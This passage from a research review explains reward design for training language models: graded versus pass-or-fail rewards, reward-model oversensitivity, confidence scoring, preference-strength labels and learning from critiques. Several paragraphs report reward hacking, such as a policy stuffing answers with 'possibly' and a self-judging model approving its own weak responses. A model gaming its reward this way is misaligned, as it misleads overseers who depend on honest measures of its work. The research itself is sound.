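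The pass-or-fail version later solved 47.4% of test problems in five languages, and the graded version solved 46.8%, a gap small enough that another training run might reverse it. Liu and colleagues suggest that six attempts give only a rough estimate of how often the model can solve a problem, and that comparing two such estimates adds more noise.

The noise could easily be large enough to matter. Suppose a translation is perfect, and the model has a 50% chance of solving the problem on each attempt. The graded reward would mark the translation down about 22% of the time, just because the model happened to do worse on its second set of six attempts. The pass-or-fail reward would do so less than 2% of the time. (This allows for the researchers' rule of using only problems that the model had solved at least twice in English.)

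Liu and colleagues found another way to learn from groups in which every attempt fails. When the model failed all six attempts at a problem while reasoning in another language, they showed it the beginning of a correct English solution and let it try again. At least one new attempt then succeeded for 70% to 80% of these problems. Adding these hints to a simpler version of the training raised the test score from 44.1% to 46.5%, although the model got no hints in the test.

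### When equally good answers get different scores

A reward model's scores are much finer than a four-level scale, but many of the differences between scores may be meaningless. In the Wimbledon example from Viswanathan and colleagues, the reward model gave different scores even to players who had won a title together.

| Answer to "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019" | Title won | Score |
|---|---|---|
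| Novak Djokovic | Men's singles | −1.3 |
| Barbora Strýcová | Women's doubles | −1.7 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | Women's doubles | −8.2 |
| Juan Sebastián Cabal | Men's doubles | −15.4 |
| Jack Sock | None | −18.8 |
| Robert Farah | Men's doubles | −19.3 |
| Martina Hingis | None | −21.9 |

Viswanathan and colleagues measure two properties of such scores. Discriminative ability is the probability that the better of two unequal answers scores higher by more than a chosen tolerance. Specificity is the probability that two equally good answers score within that tolerance of each other, and the researchers call low specificity oversensitivity. With a tolerance of 3 points, this reward model had a discriminative ability of 83.3% on the Wimbledon question but a specificity of only 25%.

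A reward model can be oversensitive even if it never puts two answers in the wrong order. Suppose the true quality of an answer is either 0 or 1, and each score is off by less than 0.5. Every good answer then scores higher than every bad one, but two good answers almost never get the same score. Treating scores as equal when the gap between them is small helps only partly. If the errors are uniformly distributed between -0.5 and 0.5, the best tolerance is two thirds of a point, which gives a discriminative ability of 78% and a specificity of 89%. Converting each score to pass or fail, with a pass mark of 0.5, would raise both to 100%.

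In practice, nobody knows in advance where the pass mark should be or how many levels of quality there are. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore estimate which scores are too close to tell apart. They score each answer four times, switching off a random 2% of the reward model's internal signals each time, and use the spread of the scores to measure the model's uncertainty. They then calculate the probability that two answers differ by less than a set amount. They group answers into a cluster if this probability is high enough for every pair, and replace each answer's score with its cluster's rank. Like tolerance-band feedback in sports coaching, the method ignores small differences.

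They tested it on questions with several correct answers, using four reward models.

| Reward model | Discriminative ability, original | Discriminative ability, clustered | Specificity, original | Specificity, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% | 97.4% | 42.4% | 52.5% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% | 96.0% | 45.2% | 50.4% |
| GRM | 97.0% | 82.6% | 41.4% | 78.5% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% | 85.4% | 35.4% | 56.0% |

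Clustering did better than passing the top half of the answers to each question. The top-half rule had a discriminative ability of about 67% and a specificity of about 60%. It passes half the answers and fails the other half even when all of them are equally good.

For GRM, clustering greatly increased specificity but also left many correct answers tied with wrong ones. As a result, the share of questions on which every correct answer outscored every wrong one fell from 83.3% to 35.3%.

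The Wimbledon scores come from Skywork V1, for which the researchers treated gaps of less than 10 points as small. If the repeated scores barely varied, clustering would put Djokovic, Strýcová and Hsieh together at the top, and Cabal and Farah in a lower cluster with Sock and Hingis, who won nothing. Clustering can remove small unwarranted gaps but not the reward model's large mistakes.

### Does clustering train better policies?

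Viswanathan and colleagues trained a reward model with a known flaw to see whether a policy would exploit small, unwarranted reward gaps. In 80% of the reward model's training pairs, the preferred answer followed the instructions and the other didn't. In the remaining 20%, the two answers were equally correct, but the preferred one used more words such as "possibly" and "maybe".

A policy trained on the original scores followed instructions better at first, then worse as it filled its answers with these words. Its answer to a riddle grew from "a casino, possibly a nightclub" into sentences that repeated "possibly". A policy trained on clustered scores used fewer of these words and continued to follow instructions well.

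The researchers then trained policies with the four real reward models, using either a weak or a strong penalty for drifting from the original model. The table shows average scores over three training runs on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. The original model scored 47.2%.

| Reward model | Weak penalty, original | Weak penalty, clustered | Strong penalty, original | Strong penalty, clustered |
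|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0% | 49.6% | 51.9% | 52.6% |
| Skywork V2 | 50.1% | 47.8% | 51.6% | 33.4% |
| GRM | 39.5% | 45.9% | 48.5% | 49.0% |
| ArmoRM | 19.1% | 38.0% | 20.8% | 45.1% |

Clustering the scores helped most where training on the original scores had made the policy much worse than the untrained model, so it mostly limited damage. With ArmoRM, even the policies trained on clustered scores did worse than the untrained model.

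Across three tests, Viswanathan and colleagues count ten clear improvements in 24 comparisons and no significant declines. But the fall from 51.6% to 33.4% with Skywork V2 was insignificant only because the three runs varied so much, with a standard deviation of 28.3 points. Two runs near 50% and one near zero would produce these figures. They report that one run failed because the policy answered the example questions in its prompt instead of the real one. This also happened in some runs without clustering, and three runs are too few to show whether clustering makes it more likely. All the experiments used GRPO and one base model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

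### What an average can hide

A checklist with many items allows many possible scores, but different answers may still get similar scores. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had a judge model mark answers to medical questions against experts' criteria, which they sorted into five classes, including accuracy and completeness. Among 16 answers to the same question, the variance of the scores was between 0.16 and 0.20 within each class, but only 0.10 for the overall average.

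This happens because an answer that does well in one class may do badly in another. If *n* classes have equal weight and the same variance σ², and the correlation between any two is ρ, the variance of their average is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)

With five classes and a correlation of 0.5, averaging removes 40% of the variance. With no correlation, it removes 80%.

Some of the variance lost in averaging is random marking error, which is worth removing. But averaging can also hide real differences between answers. For example, an accurate but incomplete answer may get the same 0.5 average as a complete but inaccurate one.

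Lan and colleagues instead trained the policy on one class at a time. Across four model sizes, this raised the final test score by 0.011 to 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over five training runs. They attribute the improvement partly to the higher variance. But their version of GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so a narrower spread alone shouldn't have made the averaged score a worse training signal. Training on one class at a time may have helped because it preserved differences in accuracy that the average had cancelled out.

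The higher variance of a single class doesn't make it a better measure of quality. If accuracy and completeness matter equally, the two answers above should get the same score. Training on accuracy alone gives them different scores, but only because it temporarily ignores completeness.

### Lucky guesses and stated confidence

When a policy answers a four-option question correctly, a pass-or-fail reward gives it 1 whether it knew the answer or guessed. Training then reinforces the guess as strongly as the knowledge. Grading the answer on a finer scale wouldn't help, because the answer is the same in both cases. To tell them apart, the grader needs more information from the policy, such as how confident it is.

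Let *c* be the probability that the policy says its answer has of being right, and let *y* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward could be

*y* − (*c* − *y*)²

The part subtracted is the Brier score, a measure first devised for weather forecasts.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.44 | −0.06 |
| 95% | 1.00 | −0.90 |

A policy whose guesses are right one time in four would earn −0.43 on average if it stated 95% confidence, compared with +0.06 if it stated 25%. In general, if the true chance of being right is *p* and the stated confidence is *c*, the average reward is *p*² − (*c* − *p*)². This is highest when the stated confidence equals the true chance, and it rises as the answer becomes more likely to be right. A rule that gives the highest average reward for stating the true chance is called a proper scoring rule.

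Not every graded reward for confidence has this property. Suppose the developer subtracts the plain distance between *c* and *y* instead of its square. A policy with a 70% chance of being right would then earn 0.40 on average by claiming to be certain and 0.28 by reporting 70% confidence. This reward has just as many levels as the squared version, but it would train the policy to be overconfident.

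Scoring confidence can also separate attempts that all fail, since a low-confidence wrong answer is penalized less than a high-confidence one. But the policy learns only to lower its confidence from such a group, not how to find the right answer.

### When partial credit changes the goal

Partial credit can train a policy to produce reliable partial successes instead of occasional full ones. Suppose that, under the four rewards for simulation programs, a policy can write either a cautious program that always runs but never passes the checks, or an ambitious one that passes 30% of the time and otherwise crashes. The cautious program earns 0.40 on average and the ambitious one 0.37, so training favours the program that never passes. Under pass or fail, the ambitious program would earn 0.30 and the cautious one 0. If the developer lowered the reward for a program that runs but fails from 0.4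 to 0.2, the ambitious program would earn more as long as it passed more than 11% of the time. This was probably a small risk for Xue and colleagues' policy, because it already passed 73% of its attempts in the first third of training.

Extra reward levels give useful information about quality if reaching them makes full success more likely and if the gaps between them are larger than the measurement error. For example, a simulation program has to run before it can give the right result, and software can reliably check whether it ran. In the translation experiment, however, six attempts were too few to tell a slightly flawed translation from a perfect one.

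Extra reward levels also encourage reward hacking if the policy can reach them without improving. In one experiment by Dash and colleagues, the same model wrote and judged the responses, and training changed both abilities at once. Over 400 steps, its instruction-following score fell from 73.9% to 55.1%, apparently because it learned to approve its own responses more readily. In a shorter run, the score rose to 77.0% when training used labelled examples to keep the judging accurate and penalised approval of failed responses.

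A separate judge with fixed standards prevents this problem, but a policy can still exploit any mistake the judge makes repeatedly. Merging levels helps only if the mistake is too small to move an answer from one level to the next. If a judge overrates answers containing the word "possibly" enough to pass a wrong one, a policy will learn to write "possibly" under pass-or-fail rewards too.

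## Should preference labels say how much better an answer is?

A preference label usually records only which of two answers a rater chose. The rater gives the same label whether the chosen answer is slightly clearer or the rejected one recommends a fatal dose of a medicine. Like a pass-or-fail mark, the label can be accurate without showing how large the difference is.

Developers can partly infer how much better an answer is from how often raters agree. Suppose 55% of raters would choose A over B, and 95% would choose C over D. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap in reward between two answers is the natural logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers the first, so the gap is about 0.2 for A over B and 2.9 for C over D.

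| Pair | Share who choose the better answer | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 55% | ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20 |
| C and D | 95% | ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 |

The second gap is about 15 times the first, but a single rater will probably choose A over B and C over D, which gives two identical labels. With 20 raters per pair, the difference is easy to see. At least 16 of them will choose C over D 99.7% of the time, but A over B only about 2% of the time.

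Raters don't have to judge the same pair repeatedly. If 73% of people prefer E to F and 73% prefer F to G, the formula puts each gap at 1 and the gap between E and G at 2, so it predicts that 88% would prefer E to G. A reward model similarly uses thousands of different pairs to learn which features people tend to prefer.

This method depends on raters disagreeing. If every rater notices a spelling mistake and chooses the answer without it, the estimated gap grows without limit, even though the mistake is trivial. More bare choices can't correct this unless some of them are between an answer with the spelling mistake and one with a different problem, such as a factual error.

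### Why close pairs are both useful and unreliable

Each choice between two answers gives P(1 − P) units of information about the reward gap, the same formula as for a test question with a slope of 1. A choice between A and B, the close pair, gives 0.25 units, about five times the 0.05 from a choice between C and D. But it takes about 400 choices between A and B for A's lead to reach twice its standard error.

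The calculation also assumes that raters notice A's slight advantage. If half of them can't see any difference and pick at random, A's share falls from 55% to 52.5%, and the number of choices needed rises to about 1,600.

*DAPPER* (2025), a paper on teaching robots from people's preferences, measured how often people can tell similar behaviours apart. The researchers told people what to look for, so each pair had a correct answer. People called about 60% of the most similar pairs indistinguishable, and that share fell to zero as the difference grew. When they did see a difference, they chose correctly more than 80% of the time, however similar the pair.

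Very different answers can also be hard to compare. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for choosing which pairs to show people. The method assumes that people's choices are unreliable both for nearly identical items and for entirely dissimilar ones. For example, a rater may struggle to choose between a good poem and a good proof, and the hesitation is weak evidence of how good either one is.

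### Comparing essays in pairs

Education researchers have long built scales from choices that don't record how much better one option is. In comparative judgement, examiners see two essays at a time and choose the better one, and the Bradley-Terry model converts their choices into a score for each essay. A harsh examiner and a lenient one may give an essay different marks but still agree on which of two essays is better.

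Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, reanalysed 101 sets of such comparisons, about three quarters of them from education. They used two measures of reliability. One estimates how much of the variation in scores is real:

reliability = (variance of the scores − average squared standard error) / variance of the scores

If the scores have a standard deviation of 2 and a typical standard error of 0.8, for example, the reliability is (4 − 0.64)/4 = 0.84. The other measure is found by splitting the judges into two random groups, scoring the essays separately from each group's choices and correlating the two sets of scores. The median reliability was 0.91 with the formula and 0.79 with the split-group method. Most of that difference is probably because each group supplies only half the data. A standard correction for this raises 0.79 to 0.88.

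Kinnear and colleagues recommend collecting ten comparisons per essay, which means each essay appears in about 20, since every comparison involves two essays. For 100 essays, that is 1,000 comparisons out of 4,950 possible pairs. The statistical model may matter less than the number of comparisons. *Comparative judgement without the fancy statistics* (Jones, 2025) found that using raw scores instead of modelled ones made the results less reliable and valid in only about a fifth of cases.

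Collecting more comparisons doesn't guarantee high reliability. Kinnear and colleagues found three sets of comparisons with reliability below 0.8, even though each item had been compared more than 100 times. In all three, members of the public compared samples of coffee, ice cream and pizza. People may like different foods, and they could also differ in which jokes or writing styles they like in a language model's answers.

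### The dispute over adaptive pairing

Close pairs are more informative, so some researchers use the results so far to pair essays with similar scores. *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order* (Whitehouse and Pollitt, 2012) reports a reliability of 0.97 for 564 geography essays that 23 teachers and examiners judged this way.

Tom Bramley argued that adaptive pairing inflates such reliability figures. If all the essays were equally good and the judges chose at random, some essays would still win their first few comparisons by luck. An adaptive program would then match these winners with one another, and the model would give extra credit to an essay that beat other winners. The scores would spread out, and the reliability formula would count much of that spread as real differences in quality.

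Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, tested this with English essays.

| Method | Reliability |
|---|---|
| Adaptive pairing | 0.97 |
| Every essay in a subset against every other | 0.82 |
| Non-adaptive pairing | 0.70 |

The non-adaptive scale was less reliable but matched the principal examiner's marks slightly better. Kinnear and colleagues also found higher reliability with adaptive pairing, though the gap was smaller. Among sets in which each essay appeared in fewer than 52 comparisons, the average reliability was 0.92 with adaptive pairing and 0.85 without it.

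According to *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024), these concerns led one company, Digital Assess, to make its pairing less adaptive. The largest platform, No More Marking, stopped investigating its own adaptive scheme. Adaptive pairing may still save labels, but its reliability needs to be checked independently. A developer who picks pairs adaptively to train a reward model could test the model on a separate set of randomly chosen pairs.

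### Asking for the strength directly

Instead of inferring strength from many choices, a developer can ask each rater for it. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, trained reward models on two public datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, in which people had compared answers on a seven-level scale from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". Their method places thresholds along the reward gap, much as Samejima's model does for partial credit:

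P(label above threshold *t*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(gap − *t*))

Suppose the thresholds are at 0.5, 1.5 and 3, with matching negative ones. The two pairs from the start of this section would then get these labels:

| Label | A compared with B (gap 0.20) | C compared with D (gap 2.94) |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 6% | 49% |
| Better | 16% | 32% |
| Slightly better | 21% | 11% |
| About equal | 24% | 5% |
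| Any level of worse | 33% | 3% |

The label "significantly better" is more than eight times as likely for the wide gap as for the narrow one, while a simple choice of the better answer is only 1.7 times as likely. The next table shows how much information one label gives about the gap under the same assumptions.

| Options for the rater | A and B | C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Two answers | 0.25 | 0.05 |
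| Two answers or "about equal" | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| Seven levels | 0.32 | 0.28 |

For C and D, one seven-level label is worth about six bare choices. For A and B, it is worth only 1.3 bare choices, and more than half of the gain over one bare choice comes from the "about equal" option. Strength labels therefore help most where raters nearly always agree on which answer is better.

Earlier methods also used strength labels, but developers set the numbers by hand. One required the chosen answer to lead by up to three extra points if the rater strongly preferred it, and another gave strong preferences up to three times the weight. Afsharrad and colleagues instead learn the thresholds from the data. They trained three language models on each dataset and tested how often the resulting reward models ranked the better answer higher on two benchmarks. Across the 12 combinations of model, dataset and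 benchmark, the best version of their method averaged 71.1%, compared with 69.4% for the best of three earlier methods. It beat all three in seven of the combinations. They did only one training run per setup, so the advantage is uncertain.

Those comparisons show how best to use strength labels, but not whether the labels are worth collecting. A more relevant test of their value is a comparison with ordinary Bradley-Terry training, which uses only the direction of each preference. With one language model and one dataset, the number of wrongly ranked pairs fell from 433 under ordinary training to 282 when training used strength labels.

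The average reward gap in those wrong rankings also fell, from 3.8 to 0.5, but some of that fall may come from a smaller reward scale. The new method penalises large thresholds, which also keeps the rewards small, whereas ordinary training has no such limit. Razin and colleagues showed that a reward model that ranks answers well may still train a policy slowly, so we can't tell from these benchmarks how much the labels would help a policy.

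### Strength without a rating scale

*Comparing Comparisons* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) avoids rating scales by showing people two pairs at once. The person says which pair is easier to judge, then gives a preference for that pair only, so they never have to make the harder choice. Someone who sees both example pairs would probably find C and D easier, and from this the program can infer that C is better than D by a larger margin than the one between A and B.

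Feng and colleagues tested the method on tasks in which robots learn to move or handle objects. They report faster learning than with earlier methods, especially in simple control problems where the strength of a preference matters most. The method could take more of raters' time with language models, because a rater would have to read four answers to give one preference, and four long answers take far longer to read than four short clips take to watch. Ease of comparison can also be a misleading measure of preference strength if people find very different items hard to compare, as Nadagouda and colleagues assume.

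A developer can also estimate how strong a preference is without asking raters. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes a method that can use agreement between raters or the time they take to decide, since people usually choose faster when their preference is strong. But long answers also take longer to read, so the method relies on local rankings of preference strength instead of treating the times as exact measurements.

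### When a strength label is falsely precise

Two raters may agree on how much better one answer is and still label the pair differently. Suppose the reward gap is 2, and one rater's threshold for "significantly better" is 1 while another's is 3. By the formula, the first rater will use that label 73% of the time and the second 27%. If a reward model is trained as though both raters had the same threshold, some of the difference between the raters will end up in the rewards it gives to answers.

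Learned thresholds solve only part of this problem. When Afsharrad and colleagues shifted labels by one level, their reward models did about as well as before, because the thresholds could shift too. A single set of thresholds can adjust for a habit that all the raters share, but it can't fit both a strict rater and a generous one. A developer could learn separate thresholds for each rater if each one labels enough pairs.

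Simulated raters don't have this problem. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) generated ratings from 1 to 10 by dividing the true scores into equal ranges, so a given score always got the same rating unless they added noise. For comparisons, they left out pairs with nearly equal scores. Such experiments can test how well a program learns from good labels, but not whether people can provide such labels.

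People's labels can also depend on what they think the model can do. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025), some people watched a video of a self-driving car obeying the law, others watched a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, and a third group watched neither. Everyone then compared pairs of clips in which one car drove faster and the other more cautiously, both within the law.

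Among the 138 people analysed, those who had seen the crash had a stronger preference for cautious driving than those who had seen the good driving. The effect was small. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person who had seen the crash would have the more cautious preferences about 65% of the time. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The analysis used only answers that people gave with extremely high confidence.

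A rater may be right to consider the car's ability. In a simulation, Dandekar and colleagues trained a program to cross a grid with cliffs, where half of its moves were subject to random error. The program earned −7.4 points on average when the simulated rater knew this, and −8.5 when the rater assumed perfect control. But for a program that did have perfect control, a rater who expected errors reduced the score from 7.9 to 3.5. The developer therefore needs to know what the rater assumed, which a label such as "slightly better" doesn't show.

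### Can training make raters more consistent?

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to get people to judge by the rule that the learning program assumes they use. Participants compared routes for a delivery vehicle on a grid. The vehicle lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin and earned 50 for reaching its destination.

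When people compare two routes, they might prefer the one that has earned more points so far or the one that shows better decisions. A vehicle that collects a coin while driving away from its destination may be ahead on points, even though it should have gone the other way. If people judge the decisions but the program treats their preferences as comparisons of points, it will learn the wrong rewards.

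In one experiment, the researchers showed people either the points or a measure of how far each route's decisions fell short of the best ones. Seeing either number made people's choices follow it more closely, and the program learned better rewards from those choices. A display can therefore influence preferences, but developers usually can't use such a display because calculating the numbers requires the rewards they are trying to learn.

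The researchers then taught people to apply one of the rules themselves, with ten people in each group. Training again led people to choose by the intended rule. The program learned better rewards from people trained to judge decisions but did comparatively poorly with people trained to count points, so more consistent labels are not always more useful.

The training also carried over only partly to a new game with different rewards. People who had learned to count points still did so, but training in the harder rule had no significant effect. Those people reported more trouble staying focused, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect the rule tired them. Changing only the wording of the question was easier, but it worked only for some rules and settings. These results may matter less for single answers from a language model, where the rules largely coincide, than for long tasks with many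 steps.

A different interface can also help people give more information in the same time. *Better AI models by incorporating user feedback into training*, an article from the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence, describes a tool that lets people explore many simulated movements and compare groups of them. Simulated skeletons trained this way performed up to 60% better than those trained from side-by-side pairs. The study had few participants, and they found the tool harder to use than ordinary comparisons.

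### When to ask for strength and when to allow ties

Choosing a level may add little time. If a rater spends three minutes reading two answers and ten more seconds choosing a level, the label takes about 6% longer. In the example above, even the close pair gives 30% more information. A developer can also merge levels later but can't split a bare "better" into strong and slight preferences. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) points out that merging "slightly better" with "better" loses information.

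The larger risk is that raters interpret the levels differently. A developer can check this by asking several raters to label the same sample of pairs. If they agree on which answer is better but not on how much better, it would be safer to use fewer levels or set separate thresholds for each rater. Strength labels are most useful when nearly everyone agrees on which answer is better but the stakes vary from pair to pair, as with the spelling mistake and the fatal dose.

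Allowing ties is more important when many answers are about equally good. In *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), simulated users who compared robots' movements made fewer errors when they could choose "About Equal", though real people might use that option differently. Forced choices between equally good answers might cancel out if people chose at random, but people may share a bias. If 60% of raters pick the longer of two equally good answers, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the longer one an undeserved lead of 0.41.

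Suppose the raters can declare a tie and do so in 80% of comparisons, but still favour the longer answer by 60 to 40 in the rest. If the developer counts each tie as half a win for each answer, the longer answer's share falls to 52% and its lead to 0.08. If the developer discards the ties, only the biased choices remain, and the lead is 0.41 again.

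## Do written critiques teach models more than scores do?

A label such as "significantly better" records how far apart two answers are, but neither a label nor a score identifies which part of an answer made the difference. If one bad line makes a model's 100-line program crash, GRPO gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in the program the same negative advantage, including those in the 99 correct lines. Training can isolate the faulty line only by comparing the scores of many programs. An error message such as "division by zero on line 73" locates it after one attempt, and a reviewer could also explain how to fix it.

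On average, students learn more from explanations than from being told only whether they were right, but explanations often include the correct answer. Critiques of a model's work can also include the answer, so a model that improves after reading one may have learned nothing from the criticism itself.

### How large could the advantage be?

*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that acts, reads feedback and never sees its reward. The learner starts with many hypotheses about the task, including the true one, and discards those that don't fit the feedback. The proofs assume that the learner can work out how good each action would be if a given hypothesis were true, and that it can tell whether a hypothesis fits the feedback. They also assume that the feedback isn't systematically misleading, so on average no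 hypothesis fits it better than the true one.

In one of their examples, a solution has *L* steps with *S* options each, and the reward is 1 only if every step is right. The table shows how the difficulty of learning grows under four kinds of feedback. The last column gives the most attempts a careful learner would need for ten steps with four options each, including the final correct attempt.

| Feedback after each attempt | Growth in difficulty | Most attempts needed |
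|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | *S* to the power *L* | 1,048,576 |
| Which step was the first wrong one | *S* × *L* | 31 |
| A correction of the first wrong step | *L* | 11 |
| The whole correct solution | constant | 2 |

A learner told where the first mistake is can settle one step at a time instead of searching through combinations of steps. This is an enormous advantage over pass-or-fail feedback, but not over scores in general. If the score counted the correct steps, the learner could change one step at a time and see whether the score rose or fell. That would take at most 22 attempts, fewer than the learner would need when told where the first mistake is.

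Xu and colleagues also prove a more general result about feedback they call discriminative, which lets the learner tell apart any two hypotheses that imply different rewards. A reviewer who writes "nice effort" on everything isn't giving this kind of feedback. By their measure of difficulty, learning from discriminative feedback is never harder than learning from the rewards themselves.

Language models may not meet the assumptions either, since a model can misread a critique. They also rarely start from scratch. A model that already finds the right steps will likely need far fewer than a million attempts with pass-or-fail feedback.

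### Asking for an answer that would earn praise

One way to train on written critiques is to turn them into instructions. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected a model's answers and had a judge model write a critique of each. They put each critique before the problem and trained the model to produce the answer that had received it. Bad answers are useful too, because the model learns from them what gets criticised. At test time, the researchers put a favourable critique before each new problem.

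Ideally, the model would then follow this rule:

P(answer | problem, critique) ∝ P(answer | problem) × P(critique | problem, answer)

Suppose a model answers 20% of problems correctly, and the judge describes 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones as "correct and clear". Asking the model for a "correct and clear" answer would raise its accuracy to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or 69%.

The real gain from this stage was much smaller in mathematics, from 27.0% to 28.8%. Luo and colleagues then added a second stage, in which the model repeatedly generated answers conditioned on favourable critiques, received new critiques and trained on those. The table compares the results with those from training on the same judge's scores.

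| Training | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 38.7% |
| GRPO | 38.4% | 43.9% |
| Imitating its own correct answers, then GRPO | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Critiques, both stages | 38.7% | 47.8% |

The model learned about as much from the critiques as from the scores, possibly because the critiques contained little about particular mistakes. The published examples contain praise for clear reasoning or complaints about wordiness, but none gives the answer or shows where an error is.

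The model learned what the critiques meant. On one mathematics test, it got 68.5% right when Luo and colleagues asked for work that would earn praise, and 17.1% when they asked for work that would earn a scathing review. Critiques could also distort training. When some favourable critiques praised brevity, the model wrote shorter answers, got more praise for brevity and trained on that, so its answers kept shrinking. The researchers had to filter out comments about length.

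### Better with help, or better alone?

*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), distinguishes critiques that a model reads during a conversation, which affect only that conversation, from feedback that changes the model's weights (its internal parameters) and therefore all its later answers. A revision written after a critique is like performance during practice. The equivalent of a retention test is a first attempt at a new problem without a critique.

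Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, trained a model to use a teacher's corrections. The model had up to four turns to solve a mathematics problem while a teacher model, which knew the answer, commented on its attempts. The model was rewarded for reaching the solution. In later tests it kept improving for up to ten turns, but on its first turn it did only about as well as a model trained without a teacher.

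Some of the improvement within a conversation could come from hints that gave the answer away. Another test avoids this problem by having a simulated user reveal the details of a mathematics problem a few at a time, without correcting the model. The model trained with a teacher solved 69.9% of these problems, compared with 63.7% for the model trained without one. When the whole problem came at once, the two were about equal (94.1% and 94.4%). The training changed the model's weights, but it mainly taught the model to use information provided by others.

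### Turning help into lasting skill

In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to improve a model's first attempts directly. The model answered a problem, read a critique from a larger model and wrote a revision. One of their methods then trained the model to give the revised answer to the original problem without seeing the critique.

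This method needs a different baseline from GRPO's. If only one of four first attempts passes but all four revisions pass, GRPO would compare the revisions with one another and give each an advantage of zero. Song and colleagues instead compare each revision with the average score of the first attempts, so each gets an advantage of +0.75. Their other method trains the model to predict the critique of its own answer, alongside ordinary reinforcement learning.

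The table shows accuracy on first attempts, with no critique to read. The two MATH500 rows are for different sets of training problems.

| Test | Untrained | GRPO without critiques | GRPO with critiques to read | Trained on revisions | Trained to predict critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary Matrix (puzzle) | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
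| Shortest Path (puzzle) | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500, first set | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| MATH500, second set | 37.6% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |

Letting the model read critiques during GRPO improved its revisions but usually not its first attempts, although those improved a lot on Binary Matrix. The two new methods did better on every test, by a wide margin on the puzzles and a modest one in mathematics.

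Training on revisions worked less well when Song and colleagues replaced the critiques with a sentence saying only whether the answer was correct, so the benefit didn't come just from having a second try. But the critic was much larger than the learner (235 billion parameters versus 8 billion), and its critiques may have given away parts of the solution as well as pointing out errors. A bare verdict removes both kinds of help, so this comparison doesn't show which one mattered.

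Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, did without a stronger critic. Their model writes a program and then rereads it alongside feedback, such as an error message. If another of its attempts at the same problem succeeded, it can see that solution too. The training method compares the probability of each token before and after the model sees the feedback:

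advantage of a token = ln(probability with feedback / probability without)

In one example, a model is asked for code that lists the numbers from 1 to *n*, then told that *n* should not be included. This comment on the whole program is turned into a separate score for each token. After reading it, the model assigns a lower probability to the part of its code that adds 1 to *n*. If that probability falls from 80% to 10%, that part gets an advantage of −2.08, while tokens whose probability doesn't change get zero.

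On 131 programming problems, this method reached 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, and matched GRPO's final result with a quarter as many attempts. Training used half of each problem's tests and the final evaluation used all of them, so these figures don't measure how well the model would do on unfamiliar problems.

They also varied what the model could read. The table gives its accuracy after 60 training steps.

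| Feedback | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Error messages and other program output | 39.9% |
| The model's own correct solution, if it had one | 42.6% |
| Both | 48.3% |

Program output alone did no better than GRPO's final result, so much of the advantage depended on seeing a correct solution. In separate experiments on science questions and software tools, the method used only the model's own correct answers, without critiques, and still beat GRPO by 70.2% to 66.6%. The model can learn a good deal by comparing a failed attempt with a successful one token by token, which GRPO's single score doesn't allow.

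The method also needs a model that can understand what it reads, as the theory assumes. It beat GRPO only slightly with small models, and did worse than GRPO with one 1.5-billion-parameter model.

### Does a model come to depend on critiques?

According to the guidance hypothesis, people who get constant feedback may do worse when it stops. The closest test for models is to let one read critiques during training, then check whether its first attempts without them get worse.

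In Song and colleagues' results, training with critiques did not generally make first attempts worse. Across nine tests, including creative writing, GRPO with critiques led to worse first attempts than GRPO without them on five and better ones on four, and most of the differences were small. Cook and colleagues' model, working alone, also did about as well as the one trained without a teacher.

But the rewards in both studies encouraged models to get the first attempt right. Song and colleagues rewarded both attempts, and Cook and colleagues reduced the reward for each extra turn. A model rewarded only for its final revision might learn to write a careless first draft and rely on the critique to fix it. Neither group tested the effect of varying how often critiques came, which the motor-skill researchers did with feedback. A closer test would give models critiques on all, half or none of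 their attempts, keep the total available reward the same, and then compare their first attempts.

### When every token gets a comment

In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher model. The probability the teacher assigns to each token the student writes can serve as feedback on that token. This provides much more feedback than one score per answer, but using all of it isn't always best.

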